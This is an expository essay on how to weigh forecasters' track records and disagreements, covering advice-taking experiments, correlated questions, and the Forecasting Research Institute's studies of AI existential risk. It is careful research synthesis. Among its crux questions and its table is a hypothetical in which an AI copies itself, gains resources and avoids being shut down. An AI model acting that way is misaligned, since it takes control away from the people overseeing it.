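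Cora would be easier to test, but she and Ada share only a handful of questions. If Cora's forecasts are usually within 10 points of Ada's, the standard deviation is at most 0.1, and 100 shared questions would give as precise a comparison as 400 with Ben.

### Questions that don't count in full

These calculations assume that each question adds independent evidence. If ten questions concern the same war and the war ends unexpectedly, all ten may go against the same forecaster. Suppose 400 questions come in 40 groups of ten, and the score differences within each group have a correlation of 0.3. The 400 questions then provide as much evidence as 400/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 108, independent questions.

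The Good Judgment Project had less of this problem because its questions ranged from bond yields to Arctic sea ice. Satopää and colleagues found that the average correlation between people's forecasts on two different questions was 0.12. That is reassuring, but it measures whether the same people gave high numbers on both questions, not whether the outcomes were linked.

Revising a forecast adds even less evidence. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) studied a later tournament from the same agency. When 80 questions had resolved, the average forecaster had made 203 forecasts on them, but there were only 80 outcomes to learn from.

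Ada can't make up for a shortage of shared questions by comparing scores on different ones. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who forecasts the base rate every morning scores 0.25. In a desert where it rains one day in ten, the same method scores 0.09. Dividing each score by the local baseline doesn't fix the comparison, because it also rescales the penalty for mistakes. A 10-point error adds 4% of the baseline in the town and 11% in the desert. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events.

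Tournament organisers usually compare each forecaster with other people on the same question. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes one such method, which subtracts the group's average score on the question from the forecaster's score and divides by the standard deviation. This helps when forecasters choose their own questions, as long as the groups are equally good, because beating a weak group by one standard deviation is easier than beating a strong one by the same margin. The timing has to match as well, since forecasting is easier the day before a deadline than three months ahead.

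### Why winners fall back

Ada may have found Ben by looking down a leaderboard for someone who scored as well as she did. In that case she should expect him to do worse next time, because people at the top of a leaderboard tend to be lucky as well as good. (If she is near the top herself, the same is true of her.)

Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions. Over that many questions, someone who is typically off by 10 points beats someone who is off by 15 about 78% of the time. But when typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner of the whole contest was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

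The best contestants all gave nearly the true probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. The less accurate contestants' scores varied more, and there were so many of them that a few happened to err in the direction of what occurred. When Aldous gave everyone larger errors, from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters did win more often, though less reliably than one might guess. He also notes that real contestants read the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their scores would vary less than those in his simulation.

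MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup forecasting contest by 0.002. He thinks a margin of about 0.02 is needed to be confident that the winner is the best forecaster, so he concludes that he probably got lucky. The runner-up had copied the bookmakers' odds throughout, so his excellent record was no evidence of how well he could judge football himself.

### Does accuracy last?

A forecaster's track record clearly reflects skill in part. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions two years in a row, although one would have expected them to fall back toward the average. *Book Review* (2016), which summarises Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, reports a year-to-year correlation in accuracy of 0.65, with about 70% of the first year's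 superforecasters keeping that status in the second.

Those two figures are hard to reconcile if keeping the status meant finishing in the top 2% again, which was the original test. If scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of superforecasters should manage that. The second-year test may have been looser. The project also put superforecasters into elite teams after their first year, and in its experiments, teamwork made people more accurate. Their later scores therefore don't cleanly measure how much of their first-year success was skill.

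Himmelstein and colleagues found that accuracy persisted less among 326 volunteers. They split 188 questions in half by date, and the correlation between people's accuracy in the two halves was 0.36 to 0.40, depending on how they measured accuracy. If skill is stable and luck accounts for the other differences in accuracy, a standard formula for test reliability implies that the correlation would reach 0.8 with about 600 questions in each half.

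Ada can use the same formula to work out roughly how much to discount a short record. Suppose the average forecaster scores 0.20 and Cora has scored 0.10. If Cora's record covers 400 questions, Ada's best estimate of Cora's underlying score is about 0.13. If it covers 94, the estimate is 0.16, and if it covers ten, it is 0.19, hardly better than average. These estimates apply if Cora comes from a group like those volunteers.

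Ada should shrink Cora's score toward the average for people like Cora, and their shared standards help Ada identify that group. If Ada knows that careful base-rate forecasters generally score about 0.15, that is a better starting point for Cora than 0.20. She can also use evidence other than scores. In the volunteers' tournament, tests of reasoning and knowledge taken beforehand gave some indication of who would do well. Past performance became a better guide after about 20 questions had resolved. Until about 40 had, the most useful part of that record was the number of forecasts each person had made, which partly reflects how often they revised their opinions.

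Weighting a crowd by skill helps too. On 64 later questions, Himmelstein and his colleagues improved the crowd's Brier score from 0.271 with equal weights to between 0.238 and 0.251 with several weightings based on past accuracy, a gain of 7% to 12%. Weights based only on the tests and questionnaires gave 0.239, so most of the gain seems to come from having any sensible way to tell strong forecasters from weak ones.

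This is consistent with the finding that equal weights are hard to beat. Wang and colleagues cite Allan Timmermann's argument that the success of equal weights depends on how much the forecasters differ in accuracy. A crowd of volunteers includes some very poor forecasters, and unequal weights can reduce their influence. Ada and Ben may not differ enough in accuracy for the difference to be worth estimating.

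### When a record carries over

A forecaster's record is useful for a new question only if that question is similar enough to the past ones. The most encouraging evidence concerns differences in subject matter. The Good Judgment Project's sponsor chose a wide mixture of topics so that specialists would have no general advantage, and the superforecasters did well across them. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* mentions a group of practised non-experts on Metaculus who appear to have beaten infectious disease modellers on several questions about the pandemic. But that comparison is between groups, and it doesn't show that any particular forecaster can move from elections to epidemics without losing accuracy.

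The time left until a question resolves is a bigger worry. On questions that stayed open for at least 12 weeks, Himmelstein and colleagues found that average accuracy declined steadily with distance from the resolution date. Satopää and colleagues found that the reasons for elite teams' advantage over ordinary trained teams also changed with time. Sixty days before the deadline, the elite teams had less noise and bias but not much more information. Closer to the deadline, better information became part of their advantage.

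Forecasters can also do well on short-term questions by expecting the status quo to hold, but over decades that expectation can be badly wrong. If a truce has a 20% chance of collapsing in each half-year, its chance of collapsing within ten years is about 99%. In the 140 questions from the earlier table, the status quo changed only about 20% of the time. Someone who answered 20% to every question would have scored about 0.16, better than the untrained individuals' 0.19. Superforecasters did far better, so they knew much more than "things usually stay the same", but part of anyone's good record in such a tournament may come from having learned that lesson.

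Ada can't easily check Ben's long-range judgement directly. His answers to 400 ten-year questions would take at least ten years to resolve, and many of the outcomes would depend on the same wars and recessions, so they would amount to far fewer than 400 independent tests. His record on one-year questions is decent evidence about this ceasefire, but it would be weak evidence about where the country's borders will be in 2050.

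Even when a question has the right subject and horizon, a good forecaster can get it wrong if the world has changed. Suppose cheap drones have made it much easier to break a truce without being identified. Ada's list of past ceasefires would then understate the danger. Ben's model might do better, because he can ask how drones change each side's incentives, or worse, because he learned which incentives matter from wars without drones. Ada can't tell which method will suffer more from their equal scores before the change. Wang and colleagues give this kind of uncertainty as a common reason for combining forecasts, since methods that adapt differently are less likely to fail together. The drones therefore make Ben's record less convincing, but they also give Ada a new reason not to rely on her list alone.

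## What happens when forecasters meet a peer who disagrees?

Ada may know how far she should move toward Ben's estimate and still not do it. Psychologists have usually found that people who hear someone else's estimate move between a fifth and a third of the way toward it.

In a typical experiment, someone estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate and then gives a final answer. The "weight of advice" is the share of the gap between the two estimates that she closes. It is 0 if she keeps her own estimate, 0.5 if she settles halfway and 1 if she adopts the other person's. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion. They also found that people form a view of an adviser quickly, and that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. A forecaster who has little evidence about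 a peer may therefore judge her too soon.

### How far people move

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. The students then saw each question again, along with their own answer and one drawn at random from the answers of 50 earlier students. They could revise their answers, and they earned a bonus for every final answer more accurate than average.

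One sample question was when the Suez Canal opened. If a student said 1905 and her adviser said 1830, the experiment's average weight of advice, 0.27, would move her estimate to 1885. Moving halfway would bring it to 1867 or 1868, closer to the correct answer of 1869.

The advisers were slightly more accurate than the students they advised, with an average error of 50 years compared with 56, so the students had no general reason to favour their own estimates. Yet 28 of the 30 students gave advice an average weight below one half. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best weight would have averaged 0.44.

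The mistake reduced their accuracy surprisingly little. Advice cut their average error from 56 years to 45, and giving it 0.17 more weight on every question would have cut the error by only another 3% to 6%. This is because someone who moves a fraction w of the way toward an equally accurate peer's estimate gets 4w(1 − w) of the reduction in error variance that she would get from moving halfway. At w = 0.27 that is 79%, however correlated their errors are.

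If Ada behaved like these students, she would go from 20% to about 29% after hearing Ben's 60%, whereas an even split of the log-odds would take her to 38%. She would still get most of the accuracy gained from an even split, at least if their forecasts are two noisy estimates of the same number. If Ben has evidence that she lacks, she could lose much more accuracy by stopping at 29%.

Ada might well move less than that. Yaniv's more knowledgeable students gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the less knowledgeable ones gave it 0.33. In a second experiment, he varied how far the advice was from each student's own answer. The more knowledgeable half gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice 0.17, while the less knowledgeable half gave distant advice about 0.5. With a weight of 0.17, Ada would end at 25%.

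Some of this caution was reasonable. A student who knows more history than most has reason to suspect that an adviser whose answer is ninety years from hers is mistaken. Ada doesn't have the same reason to suspect Ben, because his record is as good as hers and a gap of this size between them is not unusual.

Discounting distant opinions does more damage when people consult several advisers. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, people saw two, four or eight other opinions and heavily discounted the ones far from their own. Someone who does this with a panel of forecasters will tend to keep those who reason as she does and drop the others, even though the others' errors are probably less like hers.

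### Choosing when averaging would do better

The average weight of 0.27 can mislead, because few final answers reflected a weight close to it. Students stayed at or near their own answer in 58% of cases, moved most or all of the way to the adviser's in 22%, and ended near the middle in only 20%.

Soll and Larrick (2009) compared choosing one of two estimates with averaging them. Their model was based on the probability of picking the better estimator, the difference in accuracy between the two estimators, and how redundant their errors are. They were surprised to find that averaging was more effective.

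A calculation with squared errors shows why it is hard to do better by choosing one forecaster than by averaging both. Suppose Ada has a 70% chance of picking the more accurate of two forecasters. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, as hers and Ben's might, averaging the two forecasts equally beats choosing however much the two differ in accuracy, because her wrong choices, 30% of the total, add so much error. If the correlation is 0.8, as it might be with Cora, choosing wins once the worse forecaster's typical error is about 35% larger.

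So Ada loses more by choosing between her forecast and Ben's than by choosing between hers and Cora's. Unfortunately, she is more likely to choose when she disagrees with Ben, because she thinks his method is bad and it feels natural to ask which of them is right.

Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. People who know more can recall more reasons, so they discount advice more. This fits Ada and Ben quite well, and would mean Ada should take Ben more seriously after hearing his case.

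But it can't be the full explanation. In the experiment reported in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, people often ignored advice when they revised their own estimates but averaged when they combined other people's, even though they had the same feedback about past accuracy in both tasks. The researchers tested two explanations, better access to one's own reasons and an inflated opinion of oneself, and neither accounted for the difference. Ada could still use the result by writing down 20% and 60% without names and asking herself what she would tell a client who had received both forecasts.

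*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of a thesis on advice, argues that people in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but that too much trust outside the laboratory can lead to large losses. An adviser may be trying to sell something, which is a fair reason to be wary of strangers but a weak reason to discount someone whose forecasts have been scored for years.

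### Agreement that proves little

People give too little weight to those who disagree with them and take too much comfort from those who agree. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) had people estimate the calories in various foods and then revise their estimates after seeing other opinions. The researchers drew some of these opinions independently and others in a way that made them depend on one another and therefore agree more. People were more accurate after seeing the independent opinions but more confident after seeing the dependent ones.

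Suppose Cora had said 22% instead of 60%. Ada would probably have felt reassured, and perhaps stopped looking. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, Cora would often agree with her when both were wrong. Ada gains much more from averaging with Ben, even though he may leave her less sure of herself.

It is tempting to think that an average of two distant forecasts must be less reliable than an average of two close ones. If the two forecasters are equally accurate, their errors follow a bell curve and Ada knows how large those errors usually are, this is false. The gap between the forecasts then tells her nothing about how far their midpoint is from the best available forecast. (A gap can still reveal a slip or a missing fact, which is why Cora's actual 60% is worth more to Ada than a comforting 22% would have been.)

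### Does talking help?

Discussion can make individual forecasts more accurate but their average less accurate. If ten equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of 0.2, the average of their forecasts has 28% of the error variance of any one of them. If the other nine then each move halfway toward the most forceful member's forecast, their individual error variances fall to 60% of what they were. But the error variance of the group's average rises from 28% to 46% of an individual's original variance, because the average now depends mostly on one person.

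If everyone moves equally toward everyone else, the average forecast stays the same, but the individual forecasts become less independent. Suppose Ada and Ben tell each other their numbers and each moves 27% of the way toward the other's. The correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to about 0.75. Anyone who asks them both afterwards will find that they roughly agree, and may take that as support from two separate sources.

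These calculations apply to people who exchange only numbers. Forecasters who also exchange news and reasons can improve both their individual forecasts and their average, because one of them may know something the others had not taken into account.

On balance, tournament evidence favours discussion between forecasters. Teamwork made forecasters in the Good Judgment Project more accurate. The elite teams' advantage in information appeared later than their advantage in reducing noise and bias, perhaps because teammates at first mostly correct each other's lapses and then share news as it arrives. But the elite teams also had better forecasters, so comparing them with ordinary teams can't isolate the effect of discussion.

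A team can keep most of the benefit of independence if its members write down their own forecasts before anyone speaks. They can then argue as much as they like, and someone else can still see each member's original forecast.

### Eight weeks of arguing about AI

The Good Judgment Project could score its teams because its questions resolved, but nobody can yet score forecasts of whether AI will destroy humanity this century. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on such risks, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

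Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran the institute's next study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would bring them closer. They kept it to 22 people so that each could go into depth.

Eleven were sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. All had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the earlier tournament, and had stood out for good explanations and a cooperative manner. The other eleven were "concerned" participants, whom the researchers expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. To find them, the researchers began with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then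 searched more widely. Several of the concerned participants had strong public records on short-run questions, which makes them a little like Ben, but this is far from showing that the two groups had equal scores on the same questions.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

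The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics began by reading the main arguments for worrying about AI, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on the risk. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes together. The researchers moderated about 35 of these calls.

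At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.10% and the median concerned participant at 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%.

In odds, the concerned group's median was about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. Measured in log-odds, the sceptics had covered 3% of the distance between the two medians and the concerned group 5%. Had both sides moved 27%, like Yaniv's students, they would have ended near 0.5% and 6.5%. (In percentage points, the concerned group covered a fifth of the distance and the sceptics almost none.)

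Even this overstates how much the two sides persuaded each other. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to pay attention. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, which could have come from the debate. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one only corrected a typing error. Their average forecast fell slightly, from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median rose.

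### Finding and scoring the cruxes

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all events that would or wouldn't happen by 2030. Every two weeks the researchers turned about eleven of the best into questions, and everyone spent roughly ten minutes on each. The most promising became four longer questions, and participants had about an hour for each one. For every question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of an AI catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe that each person's answers implied if the event didn't happen.

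They scored the questions in two ways. "Value of information" measures how much the answer should be expected to change one person's forecast. "Value of discrimination" measures how much closer together the answer should be expected to bring two people's forecasts.

Take their example of Alice, who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will try to copy itself and avoid being shut down. If one does, she will go up to 28%, and if none does, she will drop to 15.7%. When an answer moves someone from p to q, the gain she expects in her logarithmic score is

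q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With natural logarithms, this is 0.018 for Alice if the event happens and 0.006 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives 0.0104. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.500 to her, so the crux is worth 2.08% as much. Alice's question would have ranked among the better ones for the concerned group.

The table shows the two groups' median answers for some of the more useful questions.

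| Event by 2030 | Chance of it (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
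| Major powers go to war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Progress in technology that could kill everyone | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

(Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row don't have to fit together as one person's would.)

One of the best short-run questions anyone found for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find such abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues took the pair of opponents in the middle of their ranking, who were 22.7 percentage points apart. They calculated that the pair would on average still be 21.5 points apart once this question resolved, which would close about 5% of the gap.

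Several popular topics were even less useful. Learning whether the American economy would grow by more than 4% a year to 2030, or whether AI would write academic articles and popular apps by itself, had no value for the median person on either side.

At least half of each group had some question worth 5% to 10% as much as the oracle. But each person answered 37 questions, most of them in ten minutes, so the apparent value of her best question probably came partly from careless numbers.

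The rows about people changing their minds bear directly on Ben and Cora, because each side said, in effect, that it would follow its own equivalents of Cora. The median sceptic would have moved to 1% if superforecasters as a group changed their view, but wouldn't have moved at all if alignment researchers did. The median concerned participant would have reacted strongly to the alignment researchers and more modestly to the superforecasters.

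Rosenberg and colleagues think this was probably not mere conformity. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something surprising has probably happened, even if you don't know what it was. That inference is sensible, but a sceptic could also apply it to an alignment researcher who stopped worrying or became more worried, and the median sceptic gave such a change no weight.

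### What divided them

The sceptics and the concerned participants mostly agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They were also fairly close on whether AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%.

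The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how likely AI systems were to develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The strict definition of catastrophe explains only part of the gap. Asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group still gave a median of 32% and the sceptics gave 1%.

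Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this to differences in worldview. The sceptics assumed at the outset that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. They were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics first wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Their disagreement closely resembles the one between Ada, with her list of past ceasefires, and Ben, with his causal story.

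Some readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned this account. One said that you can't call the disagreement a general difference in worldview until you know whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only on AI, it looks more like special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because there are no past examples to use. Both points seem right, and one could test whether the difference is general by giving the same people a long theoretical argument about another subject.

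### Why did they move so little?

The unflattering explanation is that both sides were stubborn. They moved much less than students do when they hear a stranger's guess about the Suez Canal. People discount opinions more when they know a lot and when the opinion is far from their own, and both conditions applied here. One reader of the institute's summary instead took the sceptics' response as evidence against the concerned side. He reasoned that if an argument fails to move clever people with good forecasting records anywhere near your position, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. He would have felt quite differently if the sceptics had gone up to 1% or 2%.

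In a survey after the project, each group could list the other's best arguments in roughly the form the other would have used, so ignorance of the other side's case probably doesn't explain why they kept disagreeing. The one notable gap, which a reader spotted, was that the sceptics' version of the concerned participants' case left out the argument that survival needs many things to go right. Several participants did update when governments began to react to GPT-4, so they weren't simply refusing to change their forecasts. They seem to have treated their opponents' opinions as much weaker evidence than the news, if they counted them as evidence at all.

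That could be rational. The sceptics already knew from an earlier tournament that informed people were far more worried than they were. If they had allowed for this in their opening forecasts, hearing it again gave them no reason to change them. The same goes for arguments they had already considered. Two people with different priors can also share all their evidence and still disagree, as Ada and Ben could.

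But this defence has to work for both camps, so each needs some reason to trust its own starting point over the other's. Good scores on one-year questions can't show whose starting point is better for 2100. If the camps had treated each other as equals and averaged their forecasts, they would also have had to agree on how to average them. Averaging the log-odds of their final medians gives 1.7%, while averaging the percentages gives 10%. The choice of method barely mattered for Ada and Ben, but here it changes the answer sixfold.

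The remaining possibility is that both sides are open to evidence that won't arrive for decades. For the median concerned participant, the most valuable question was whether AI would bring about transformative economic growth, which was worth 9% of the oracle. It was the only question that ran to 2070 instead of 2030, and the next best was worth 2.4%. But it was worth almost nothing to the median sceptic, so waiting longer wouldn't necessarily have helped.

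The scores are low partly because of arithmetic. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, since 10% of 1% already accounts for her whole forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that people would probably disagree less already if one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, but that isn't true in general. In the Institute's own example, Alice is at 1% and Bob at 40% because she thinks rapid economic growth by 2030 is very unlikely and he doesn't, and they would agree almost completely once they knew whether it had happened. The participants apparently weren't like Alice and Bob, because they disagreed about what the events would mean as well as about whether many of them would happen.

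The study's design makes it hard to separate these explanations. All 22 people took part in the discussions, so there was no comparison group that made forecasts twice without them, and the effect of talking is hard to distinguish from the effect of that spring's dramatic AI developments. The researchers chose people who disagreed strongly and seemed cooperative, so the result may not hold for people with moderate views. With eleven people on each side, one or two changing their minds can shift a median. The participants also judged each crux separately, and several alarming events in the same year might have moved a sceptic much further than any one of them.

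Judging whether participants were stubborn requires knowing how far each should have moved, which depends on how reliable each side is on questions of this kind. A better design might start by asking participants for two forecasts, one based only on their own reasoning and one that also weighs other people's views. It would then give some pairs only each other's forecasts and other pairs the full arguments. That would at least show whether participants had already allowed for the other camp's views.

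Participants in adversarial collaborations often change their views only a little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scientists had run studies together and could look at the results, whereas the AI forecasters had to stop before any of their 2030 questions came due.

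Most of those questions will resolve by 2030, and the results will test both sides' forecasts even if the two sides still disagree. If evaluators have found the dangerous abilities by then, the concerned group will have given that outcome 25 times the probability the sceptics did (25% against 1%). If they haven't, the sceptics will have given the outcome only about 1.3 times the probability the concerned group did (99% against 75%). The institute leaves open how much a good record on AI in 2030 should increase anyone's trust in a forecast for 2100.

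## Do the rival camps on AI have equal records?

Some short-run forecasts about AI have resolved. The most useful come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The sceptics gave their low estimates in this tournament, before the adversarial collaboration began. Superforecasters and experts answered the same questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate. Some of these questions resolved by 2025 and others concern 2100, so we can check whether two groups that disagree about the danger from AI are equally accurate on nearer questions.

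### The tournament

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but then counts answers from 88 superforecasters.) They worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and explaining their reasoning, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations. It couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, so it rewarded long-run forecasts by "reciprocal scoring", in which each person also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and earned a higher score for closer guesses.

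The table shows the median forecasts on AI. "Catastrophe" means AI causes more than a tenth of humanity to die within five years, and "extinction" means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
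| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In odds, the experts' median for extinction is about 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

Estimates of probabilities this small depend heavily on the question's wording. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that when the institute asked the public for odds instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. An institute staff member replied that the wording had probably affected tournament participants less, but that forecasts of very low probabilities had received little study. If the wording shifted both groups' log-odds equally, the gap between them would stay the same on that scale, though both groups' estimates would change.

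Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that at least part of the disagreement about AI comes from differences in general worldview, as the researchers behind the adversarial collaboration thought.

Despite the gap, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the various risks. Someone deciding where to make a small donation may therefore not need to know which group is right.

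### Why neither side moved

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find it puzzling that four months of discussion changed so few minds if participants were updating by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm their existing views, with little fear of being embarrassed by events soon. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

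The worried participants gave moderate forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, but this is weak evidence that they had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it passes some level of ability would make similar forecasts. Their misjudgments of other people's opinions are better evidence that they had spent too much time with like-minded people.

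Some participants gave more mundane reasons in the comments on the announcement. They had argued in written threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were an unusual group to begin with, since about 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common.

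*The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He said many other superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. In May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, the institute asked a few forecasters again, and most kept their forecasts.

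The reciprocal scores are a weak substitute for a long-run record. Superforecasters scored better than experts, and the high scorers in both groups were less worried. The median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, but that top fifth of experts was five people. According to Hadshar, the two groups were about equally good at predicting what experts would say, and superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so their higher scores may only reflect how well they know one another.

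### A tie on 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's short notice of the results says that its scoring covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's longer summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 57th. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile.

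The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. That would move someone from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile, a far bigger gain than anyone could have got by choosing the better group.

But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Even the median forecast didn't beat the trend line. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. So the groups may have tied because neither knew much beyond the current trend, and the tie doesn't show that both were very good.

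The tie also hides opposite mistakes. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Both groups were too optimistic about both technologies, the experts more so.

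In the next set of questions, on AI, the superforecasters again expected less change, but this time they were less accurate because the technology took off. Their caution had helped them on technologies that stalled. Whether the two groups come out equal may therefore depend on how many questions the organisers happened to ask about each kind of technology.

The institute also looked for a link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates to believe.

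Skill and risk estimates could still be related, because 38 questions measure one person's skill badly. Himmelstein and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.38 between forecasters' scores on two sets of 94 questions, which implies a correlation of only about 0.2 between sets of 38. If the true correlation between skill and low estimates of risk were 0.3, it would appear as about 0.13 with skill measured this poorly. Among 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the researchers would miss the link more often than not.

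A reader of the institute's announcement suspected a link in the other direction, between a better record and more concern about AI. He listed several forecasters and groups with outstanding records in a different contest, and said most of them rated the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. He admitted that the list was short and that he may have noticed the pattern because he shares their view.

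### The questions about AI

Four of the resolved questions were about how well AI would do on tests. Three were about the score it would reach by a given date on MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. The fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

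| | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more each time.

The following arithmetic only illustrates how much this should change anyone's opinion of the two groups. Suppose Ada is comparing the hypothesis that the experts' way of thinking is the better guide to AI progress with the hypothesis that the superforecasters' way is. By Bayes' rule, each outcome multiplies the odds in favour of the experts by the ratio in the last column. If the four outcomes were independent, the four ratios together would multiply those odds by about 65.

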